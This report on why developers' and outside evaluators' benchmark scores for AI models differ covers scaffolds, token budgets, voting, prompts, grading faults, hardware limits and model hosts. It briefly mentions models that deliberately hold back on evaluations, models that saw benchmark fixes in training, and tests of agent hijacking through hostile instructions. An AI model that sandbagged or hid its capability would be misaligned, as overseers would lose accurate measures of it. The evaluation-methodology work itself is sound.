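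The case for a common scaffold is weaker if the scaffold favours some models. CAIS's results suggest that Terminus-2 does, since GPT-5.4 scored about 7 points below OpenAI's figure with it, while Opus 4.6 scored 3 points above Anthropic's. However, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, which found that scores shifted but the order of the agents stayed stable. A common scaffold may therefore work well for ranking models whose scores are far apart but badly for the close comparisons that attract most attention.

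Outside evaluators may not have a developer's scaffold or know how to configure it. Developers can help with this, as OpenAI did when it gave METR (2026) a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors" for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a guide lets an evaluator measure the product as its developer intends while keeping control of the run. In this case, METR had to work under a non-disclosure agreement and get OpenAI's approval for its post.

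Without help, an evaluator has to tune the scaffolds itself, and it may put more effort into some models than others. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and much less on the rest. Differences between the models' scores may partly reflect how long METR worked on each model's scaffold.

ARC Prize decided to publish both standard and adapter scores for its benchmark because it regards them as measuring different things. Publishing both also guards against saturation, where a benchmark becomes so easy that it no longer separates the best models. In December, the three leading companies' adapter scores were within 3 points of one another, while their standard scores spanned 31 points.

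This policy is a good model for other evaluators. Running a second scaffold on every model would double the number of runs, but an evaluator could use it only for models whose developer reports a much higher score than the evaluator measured. If the developer's scaffold closes the gap, as Codex nearly did for GPT-5.4, the evaluator has found the main cause. Otherwise, the evaluator can check compute, model version and scoring next.

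The two scores need labels wherever they appear. ARC Prize promises to label every result with the harness used, but its *Results* page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and no labels. That column lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% alongside GPT-6's 99.95%, so a reader could easily repeat the comparison that TNW had to correct.

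## Differences caused by compute, attempts and model access

Two evaluators who use the same scaffold can still get different scores if one lets the model think longer, make more attempts or run without safeguards. Readers can easily miss these differences because many published scores come without a token count or number of attempts.

### Reasoning effort and token budgets

The amount of thinking a model does varies greatly with its reasoning effort. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. If the effort is raised but the token and time limits are not, the model may run out of tokens or time before it answers.

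In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks to measure the effect of larger budgets. All the runs used the same simple scaffold, which summarised long histories and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the usual budget, or the top of the range where the usual budget is a range.

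| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain is imprecise because the study used only 12 of its problems, and it varied widely between models.

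UK AISI's own account of this work, *More compute, more capability*, gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The figures are compatible because AISI's is measured from a budget of 1 million tokens, well below the top of the usual range. An outside evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens could therefore report a much lower score than a developer who allows 16 million, but an evaluator who also allows 16 million would get almost the same score as with 30 million.

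Token budgets are hard to compare because evaluators count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues count all input, output and reasoning tokens. Input tokens add up quickly because a scaffold resends the history to the model at every step. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) instead uses a weighted count, which adds the output tokens, 23% of the unique input tokens and 2% of the total input tokens. A run with 150,000 output tokens, 400,000 unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens would come to 442,000 weighted tokens. That is within CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, but it is more than 10 million tokens by McFadyen and colleagues' count.

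A tight token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, at least for software and cybersecurity tasks. If the developer uses a larger budget than the third party, most of the offset should come from the longest tasks. An analyst can check this if both parties publish results for each task.

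### One attempt, the best of several, or a vote

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its probability of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A developer who reports the best of three attempts could therefore report a score 36 percentage points higher than an outside evaluator who allows one, even if both ran the model identically.

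Applying the formula to a benchmark's average score usually overstates the gain from extra attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A model that misreads an instruction once will often misread it again. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and can't solve the other half at all. Its average is still 30% per attempt, but three attempts raise its score only to 47%.

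An outside evaluator can match a developer's best-of-k score more accurately by running each task n times, with n at least as large as k. If c of those attempts succeed, the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Three successes in ten attempts give 71% for k = 3. Averaging this figure over the tasks gives the score to compare with the developer's.

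Repeating a test can reduce random error without raising the score, as long as the model isn't credited for its best try. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists three to five repeats for several benchmarks scored by pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt.

A best-of-k score also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer with good tests can do this, but a person asking a difficult science question often can't. The assumption matters in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, who gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further submissions raised success by 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models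 often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, and the evaluator marks only the most common answer. Choosing that answer doesn't require an answer key. Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any other, and hurts otherwise. With two possible answers, a vote over 64 answers is correct about 95% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 5% of the time if that chance is 40%.

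### The Grok 3 dispute

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a "cons@64" score of 93.3% for the company's new model on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. A cons@64 score is based on the majority vote of 64 answers. According to the news site Data Phoenix, an OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing xAI's figures with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort.

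| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not reported in the comparison |

Grok 3 scores 6.7 points higher than o3-mini when its answer is chosen by a vote over 64 attempts and o3-mini gets one attempt, but 9.3 points lower when both get one. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix found this only partly convincing, because OpenAI had given the advantage of voting to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with a single attempt. Other participants argued that equal numbers of attempts would not make the comparison fair without equal compute, which is reasonable because one model may use far more tokens per attempt than another.

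xAI had published its single-attempt scores too, so the dispute was about the comparison and not about hidden results. It still shows how an offset can arise without any disagreement about the model. An outsider who gave Grok 3 one attempt per question and got exactly xAI's 77.3% would record an offset of +16 against the headline score.

### o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI had used far more compute for its o3 preview in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results at two levels of compute on 100 semi-private puzzles:

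| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. The high-compute run used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of roughly 1.6 points per doubling. Only the low-compute run met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit.

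The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Those seven explain at most 7 of the 23 points by which this run trailed the preview's low-compute run. OpenAI had reduced the compute, tuned the model for chat and changed its training, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from compute. The best models have since become much better at the benchmark, and Epoch AI's model page *Grok-3 mini* lists 99% as the top score.

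### Prompts and training for the test

Developers have more time than outsiders to find a prompt that suits their model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on three mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level but gives no mathematical advice, so some of the gain may come from answers being easier to mark.

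A gain of that size can change a ranking. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three benchmarks, about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's figures for DeepSeek match the ones it published two months earlier, before GLM-5.2 existed, so CAISI probably didn't rerun DeepSeek's model with Z.ai's prompt. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2 would probably have fallen behind. Giving each model its developer's recommended prompt is defensible, but it favors developers who publish a good one.

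An evaluator who tries many prompts should choose one on a separate development set rather than by its score on the final test, where part of the best prompt's lead will be due to luck. CAISI uses this split in a different kind of test, which measures whether hostile instructions can take over an agent. It picks the most effective of 31 public attacks on the development set, then measures that attack on the test set.

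Training a model on tasks like those in the benchmark is a bigger change than altering its prompt. OpenAI had done this with o3-preview, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training for comparison. Specialised training can be very effective on these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters trained specifically for them, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That is between the released o3's two scores, though the tests may not have used the same puzzles. The result does not show that the network rivals o3 in general.

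Such training can be legitimate if the goal is to measure the best performance anyone can get from the model. Outsiders with only ordinary API access usually can't repeat it, but any well-equipped evaluator can try if the model's weights are open.

### Internal versions and safeguards

Developers sometimes give outside evaluators a model version that the public can't use, and that version may change during the evaluation. Anthropic gave AISI two successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks. A score recorded only as "Mythos Preview" would not identify which checkpoint produced it.

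Safeguards can lower a capability score because evaluators usually count a refusal as a failure. If a model would solve 40% of tasks but its safeguards block a quarter of the tasks it would solve, its measured score is 30%. A developer testing without safeguards would show an offset of +10 percentage points, even if both sides ran the model properly.

CAISI tested the capabilities of American models using versions without system-level safeguards, such as programs that screen requests. The refusals that developers train into the models themselves stayed active, so the scores could still be too low. In CAISI's separate test of safeguards on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, GLM-5.2 never refused. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain why it scored 21.4% on the full benchmark, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

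An evaluator with both versions can measure the effect directly by running the same tasks on each. OpenAI gave METR both the final and "railfree" versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. The reasoning helps distinguish a model that failed from one that deliberately held back.

### Scores from developers and government institutes

There are fewer usable pairs of developer and third-party scores than there are official evaluations. METR uses its own suite of software tasks to measure time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate), so developers often have no matching score. Z.ai reported no results for three of the four areas in CAISI's assessment (cybersecurity, resistance to hijacking and safeguards).

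SWE-bench Verified does provide pairs of developer and third-party scores. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, and CAISI measured 89.6% with a standard error of 1.4 points, an offset of +4.3 points. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 80.8% and CAISI measured 79%. That offset of +1.8 points could easily be noise.

CAISI hasn't published how much its prompt, scaffold and token budget each contribute to its generally low scores on this benchmark. The budget may matter less than the other two. McFadyen and colleagues found that more tokens barely helped on the similar SWE-Bench Pro once the budget was large. CAISI's 500,000 weighted tokens can correspond to a large budget. The 11 tasks CAISI left out can account for only a small part of the offset.

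CAISI's scores agreed more closely with developers' scores on benchmarks that need no agent. Besides DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on that benchmark and on AIME 2026, using the developers' recommended settings and maximum thinking. These results suggest that matching the settings removes most of the offset on such tests. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because CAISI ran the tests to check its own configuration and would presumably have looked for a fault if the scores had differed.

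Z.ai also claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability is roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at similar token consumption. On PortBench, CAISI's private software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, scored 60%. CAISI gave every model the same token budget, so the disagreement is more likely due to the choice of benchmarks than to compute. The offset between the developer's and CAISI's measurements can't be calculated without a shared benchmark.

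Official evaluations also differ from one another. CAISI's report of 8 July scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. A joint report by UK AISI and CAISI two weeks later gave 24%. Neither report explains the 2.6-point difference. A developer's score that differed from either by a similar amount would not be good evidence of bias.

### How an evaluator can estimate what it missed

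The most direct test for under-elicitation is to raise the token budget until the score stops rising. An evaluator can run every task once with a large budget, record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, and use those counts to calculate the score at any smaller budget without further runs. This shortcut may fail if the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain, since the model might work differently with a smaller budget.

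McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope of this curve at the largest budget, B:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Anything below 1 counts as a plateau, which means that doubling the token budget added less than 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, where each curve combined 500 runs, a curve could still count as a plateau with one late success but not with two. Each FrontierMath curve had only 60 runs, so a single late success was enough to disqualify it. Finding no late successes in 60 runs is also weak evidence of a plateau, because that would be unsurprising even if 4% of runs could succeed late.

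A plateau can have different causes. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview's score levelled off near the top of the scale, where little was left to gain. The scaffold or a time limit can also hold a model back, in which case more tokens won't help but a different setup might.

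An easier check is to count the failed runs that ended because they reached the limit. If these make up 4% of all runs, a larger budget can raise the score by at most 4 percentage points, provided it doesn't change how the model approaches the task. Evaluators could easily publish this percentage with every score.

Large budgets are often affordable. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will never succeed. The budget with the lowest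 cost per success is sensible for using the model economically. It is too low for finding the limit of the model's ability, because at that budget each additional success still costs no more than the average one.

An evaluator can't detect a poor prompt or an unsuitable tool from budgets. To check for these, the evaluator can give several teams the same model and tasks and have them work independently. Suppose one team solves 50 of 100 tasks and another solves 48, with 40 in common, so that together they show the model can solve 58. Part of this gain comes from having two attempts, so each team should also run its own setup twice. If one team's two runs together solve 55 tasks, only about 3 of the 58 are evidence of a benefit from the other team's approach. Agreement between teams is reassuring only if they tried different approaches.

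The evaluator should report what it tried, including the prompts and settings that did not help. Otherwise a reader can't tell a thorough search from a single default run. Third-party evaluators may still have to rely partly on the developer. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it took into account OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and about the tools and resources available to the model.

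### When the outside score is the biased one

A model can fail a task it is capable of doing for many reasons, but it seldom completes a long task by accident. A capability score is therefore often a lower bound on what the model could do with more compute or a better setup. AISI treats the score as a lower bound whenever it is still rising at the largest budget tested.

Differences in token budget matter most when a decision depends on whether a model has passed a threshold. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If that pattern held here, the model would pass a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. An outside evaluator who stopped at 2 million would report 5%, far below the threshold. If the developer reported 30%,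 its offset would be +25 points, but the outside score would be the misleading one.

Token budgets also affect measured time horizons. UK AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' time horizon on its cyber tasks (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because, according to UK AISI, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones do. An evaluator that keeps the same limit for years will therefore tend to underestimate progress, and the gap between its results and those of developers who raise their limits may grow.

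The number of attempts also affects the result. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. If its true success rate is 10%, three attempts would have had only a 27% chance of producing at least one success, so the evaluators would probably have reported that it could not complete the range. Even with ten attempts, there is about a 35% chance that all of them would fail.

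Some scores are not lower bounds on capability, because training on the test questions, cheating and choosing the luckiest of many runs all push scores up. Feedback on whether an answer is correct also raises scores, and real users may not have it. More compute doesn't always raise scores, as HealthBench shows. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains from more compute may not extend to all software tasks.

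An evaluator should rule out these faults before treating the higher of two scores as the better estimate. If none applies, people making safety decisions should give more weight to the higher score, even when it comes from the developer. Two low scores that agree are only weak evidence of low capability if both parties stopped testing early.

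## Differences caused by scoring, infrastructure and model hosting

Two parties can test the same model version in the same scaffold, with the same token budget, and still publish different scores. They may grade the answers with different programs, run the tasks on different machines or access the model through different hosting companies. These differences have little to do with the model, but a serious fault in the grading, machines or hosting can change a score more than a new scaffold would.

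### Finding the answer in a reply

A scoring program has to find the answer in a model's reply before marking it, so a correct answer in an unexpected place may get no credit.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, looked for faults of this kind in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran ten models on 48,662 questions and found 15 recurring faults that changed scores without any change in the model. These are some of the largest effects:

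| Setting | Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers | Gemma-4, CTI-Bench | 0.2% (counted as wrong) | 100% (left out) |
| Output limit | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% (5 tokens) | 81.4% (16 tokens) |
| Matching rule | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% (whole reply must match) | 80.0% (start of reply must match) |
| Marking method | Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7% (written answer) | 86.6% (most probable choice) |

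CTI-Bench's own code could read only two of Gemma-4's answers to 1,000 questions on one task, and both were right. The code leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so it reports a perfect score. With more tolerant answer extraction, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

SecEval allows five tokens per answer, which is enough for a letter, but Microsoft's Azure service rejects any limit below 16. So every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and its 0.3% score came from letters that the scoring program found in the error messages.

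A stop sequence, a piece of text that ends the model's output, had an even larger effect. RedSage-Bench cuts off the output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break early in its reasoning, so its answers were empty. Its score rose by 85.9 points once Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens and stripped out the reasoning before marking.

Most models lose far less. Switching between RedSage-Bench's matching rules changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 1.3 points. The median difference between the two marking methods was 2.8 points. The problems with the stop sequence and the output limit each affected one model in ten. Smaller errors are more likely to be published, because a careful evaluator would investigate a score of 0.3%, while a score that is 3 points too low looks normal.

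Leaving out unreadable answers distorted scores more widely. On another benchmark, AthenaBench, it had raised nine of the ten models' scores on one task, by a median of 55.9 points. The more often a model fails to answer properly, the more this error inflates its score.

Berriche and colleagues then reran all the evaluations with settings as uniform as the benchmarks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The exception, GPT-5.4, never moved by more than one place. RedSage-Qwen3, which comes from the team that made RedSage-Bench, dropped two places on that benchmark. People who write a benchmark while building a model may unknowingly fit the scoring to how their own model tends to answer.

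These results compare different settings, not developers with outsiders, and they may not apply to other fields. But they show how easily developer and third-party measurements could diverge. The eight benchmarks' documentation was enough to reproduce only 28 of 72 settings. An outsider has to take the rest from the code, if it is available, or guess.

### Test suites and judges

Coding benchmarks run tests on the model's code, so they don't need to extract an answer from its output, but the tests can be wrong too. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these. Some tests were too narrow. One set imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never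 mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests were too broad and checked for features the description didn't ask for.

About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 84%, but Claude Fable 5 has scored 95%, so it must have solved at least 57 of them. OpenAI attributes such successes to models having seen the official fixes during training. All the leading models it tested could reproduce details of at least some of the problems or fixes.

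Neither fault creates much of an offset, since the developer and the third party run the same tests on the same model. But an offset can arise if their test environments differ. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, even when the model's code was correct.

Other benchmarks use a second language model as a judge. Epoch AI gives the example of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the judge extracts the answer and decides whether it is correct. Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the judge rejects a share r of the right answers and accepts a share a of the wrong ones. The score is then

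score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. A strict judge that rejects 6% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones gives it a score of 75.4%. A lenient judge that rejects 1% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones gives it 81.2%. The scores differ by almost 6 points, although both judges marked the same answers.

Running both judges on the same saved replies isolates the effect of the choice of judge. A person can then grade the replies on which the judges disagree. This doesn't work for tau-bench, where a second model plays the customer. The conversation depends on which model plays that role, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole test.

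### Two versions of FrontierMath

A benchmark's questions or official answers can also be wrong. FrontierMath's mathematicians reviewed each other's problems, and second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 had errors, according to Epoch AI. The true figure was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the problems, the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records what changed when the corrected version came out on 12 June:

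| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Left unchanged | 172 | 31 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

While everyone used version 1, the errors lowered developers' and outsiders' scores alike, so they mostly cancelled out when calculating the offset between them. They don't cancel out if an analyst compares a version 1 score with a version 2 score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on version 2 but that scores are "higher across the board".

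No fixed number of points can convert one version's scores into the other's. If a share e of the old problems had errors that made a correct answer count as wrong, and a model solves a share s of sound problems, then

version 1 score = (1 − e) × s

version 2 score = s

and the gap is e × s, which grows with the model's ability. With e at 43%, Epoch AI's figure for Tiers 1–3, the gap is 9 points for a model that solves 20% of sound problems. For Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on version 2, it would be 37 points.

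Dividing an old score by 1 − e, as Epoch AI does for its index of model capabilities, gives only a rough conversion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 51.7% on Tiers 1–3, from before the correction. Dividing by 0.57 gives 91%, which is higher than the 87% that put Fable 5 at the top of the new leaderboard in June. The converted score is probably too high, perhaps because GPT-5.5 answered some faulty problems as they were intended and got credit for it. If an outside evaluator measured GPT-5.5 at, say, 80% on version 2, an analyst who ignored the version numbers would record an offset of −28 points.

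Epoch AI treats the two versions as separate benchmarks in its index and uses only the version 2 score when a model has both. Analysts who measure offsets should do the same. If both parties kept per-problem results, they could also compare scores on the unchanged problems.

An evaluator can sometimes correct an old score without new runs, depending on the fault. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and the other with a faulty statement. It could regrade the saved answers to the first problem, but it had to give the corrected version of the second to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4.

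### Prompts and sampling

Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and found no statistically significant differences in scores. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of 12 questions out of 198, but the test was too small to rule out an effect of a few points.

The cybersecurity audit found much larger effects, mostly because a prompt or temperature changed the format of the answers. CyberMetric's prompt contains a placeholder to show where the answer should go. Four of the ten models copied the placeholder, left the answer blank or continued the instructions, but gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder. On an AthenaBench task where the scoring program reads only the last line, they compared a plain prompt with one that included examples and one that asked for reasoning. The choice of prompt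 changed scores by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40.

Sampling settings can also affect scores. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released code in effect always takes the most probable next token. For Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, the two settings gave scores 40 points apart, and 274 of the 500 answers changed between right and wrong. If a developer followed the paper and a third party ran the code, both could reasonably say they used the official settings.

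An analyst who suspects that the prompt caused the offset should therefore first count the unreadable answers in both the developer's and the third party's results. If there are hardly any, the prompt probably explains little of the offset on a question-and-answer test. This inference doesn't hold for agents, because their prompts also affect how the model works through a task.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

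Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut a task down as soon as it used more, while the official leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

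Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the specification | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the specification prevented crashes but did not detectably raise the score. Anthropic says most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway, because the model was not on its way to a solution. The scores alone are weak evidence for this. The score rose by 6 points in total, with nearly 4 of those gained above three times the specification and so roughly 2 below it. If crashes had struck at random, the drop in errors would have raised the score of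 a model that solves 60% of tasks by about the same amount, 2.2 points.

Beyond the threefold mark, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so better reliability can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory also let the model use methods it couldn't use before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of Python libraries, which uses up a small machine's memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and need little memory. Strict limits therefore favor models that use less memory, and changing the limits slightly changes what the evaluation measures.

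The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Scores on 227 problems, with ten attempts each, were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. If runs vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, this difference has a standard error of about 1 point and could be due to chance. However, scores rose steadily with memory.

Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points on agentic benchmarks until they know the setups match. That seems reasonable for Terminal-Bench, where the spread between moderate settings was just under 2 points before counting ordinary sampling error.

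### Why the noise is one-sided

A crash or timeout can turn a success into a failure but almost never the reverse. If a share f of attempts fails for reasons unrelated to the model, the failures strike at random and the evaluator counts them as wrong answers, the score drops from p to

p × (1 − f)

The loss, p × f, is largest for strong models. An error rate of 5% lowers a true score of 90% by 4.5 points, but a true score of 20% by only 1 point. This noise acts as a bias because repeating the test won't remove the loss if the error rate stays the same.

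Anthropic points out that a developer can protect its test runs by dedicating hardware to them, while an outside evaluator shares the public API with other customers. Anthropic has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the API, but it has not measured this. If a developer had the lowest error rate in Anthropic's experiment and an outside evaluator had the highest, the developer's score would be about 4 points higher for a model with a true score of 80%.

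Developers have an interest in blaming low outside scores on bad infrastructure. But Anthropic's example came from a fault in its own cluster, so developers' runs can also have faults. Third parties have recorded similar trouble in their own runs, especially just after a model's launch. When Epoch AI first ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries each, and Epoch marked them as wrong. A later run had no such errors.

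Ten problems failed in this way for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38%. The failures lowered its score by about 1.4 points if they were random, and by 3.4 points at most. Grok 4 may have lost much more. It solved one of the 48 Tier 4 problems, a score of 2%, and Epoch AI reported API errors on eight problems, possibly including the one it solved. Without the errors, it could have scored as high as 19%, far outside the stated standard error of 2 points.

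Leaving out attempts that end in request errors makes the score too high, because long tasks need more requests, which gives them more chances to fail, and they also tend to be harder. Epoch AI used a better method for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose hosting company returned many errors. It drew 100 problems at random and retried each one until the attempt finished. This gives a larger standard error but removes the bias from failed requests.

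Evaluators sometimes test a model without using its API. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff ran the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website after API timeouts with GPT-5.2 Pro, and that the model solved 15 of 48. The website may use different settings from the API, so evaluators should record how they accessed the model when they report such a score.

### The same open model from different hosts

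Many companies host the same open-weight models and sell access to them. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with four runs each and everything else the same. Every model's scores differed between hosts, and Epoch AI calls the choice of host the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Small differences may still be due to chance. Under the assumptions in Miller's example, scores from two hosts with identical service would often differ by 2 points and occasionally by 4.

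Many of the differences came from simple faults. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, which cap how many a customer can send. Others returned empty or cut-off replies before the model reached its token limit, or set that limit lower than advertised. A proper test of the larger gpt-oss model on GPQA Diamond requires more than 32,000 tokens per answer, so Epoch AI excluded three hosts that did not allow that many. Amazon's service never received the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, the intermediary Epoch AI used, so gpt-oss performed the same there at low, medium and high effort.

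Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries, so the comparison mixes the quality of a host's answers with the reliability of its service. A combined measure is useful for choosing a host, but Epoch AI normally tries to clear all errors before publishing scores on its own leaderboard.

Hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the older Qwen3. They usually fix such bugs over time, but outside evaluators want to publish soon after a release. If hosting explains part of the offset for open models, the offset should shrink when the evaluator repeats the test a month or two later with the same settings.

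Using the developer's own API would avoid most of these problems, but evaluators with private questions may not want to send them to the developer, and other hosts often promise better data security. Epoch AI used another host to run DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath only after finding that the model performed equally well on public benchmarks through that host and through DeepSeek's API.

Evaluators also look for hosting faults by trying to reproduce the developer's published score. This is practical, but it makes the developer's score the reference value. An evaluator who keeps changing hosts until the scores match can no longer use that benchmark to test the developer for bias. Evaluators can keep the test independent of the developer's score by comparing hosts with one another, or with a copy of the model on their own machines.

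### Sizes, directions and traces in the logs

| Cause | Typical size | Usual direction | How it shows in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for finding or matching answers | Median 1 point, up to 80 | Lower score for the stricter rule | Right answers marked wrong |
| Unreadable answers left out | Median 56 points on one task, up to 100 | Higher score for whoever leaves them out | Fewer marked answers than questions |
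| Different judges | Depends on their error rates | Either | Same reply, different marks |
| Different test environments | No good estimate | Lower score where tests break | Tests fail on code that is correct |
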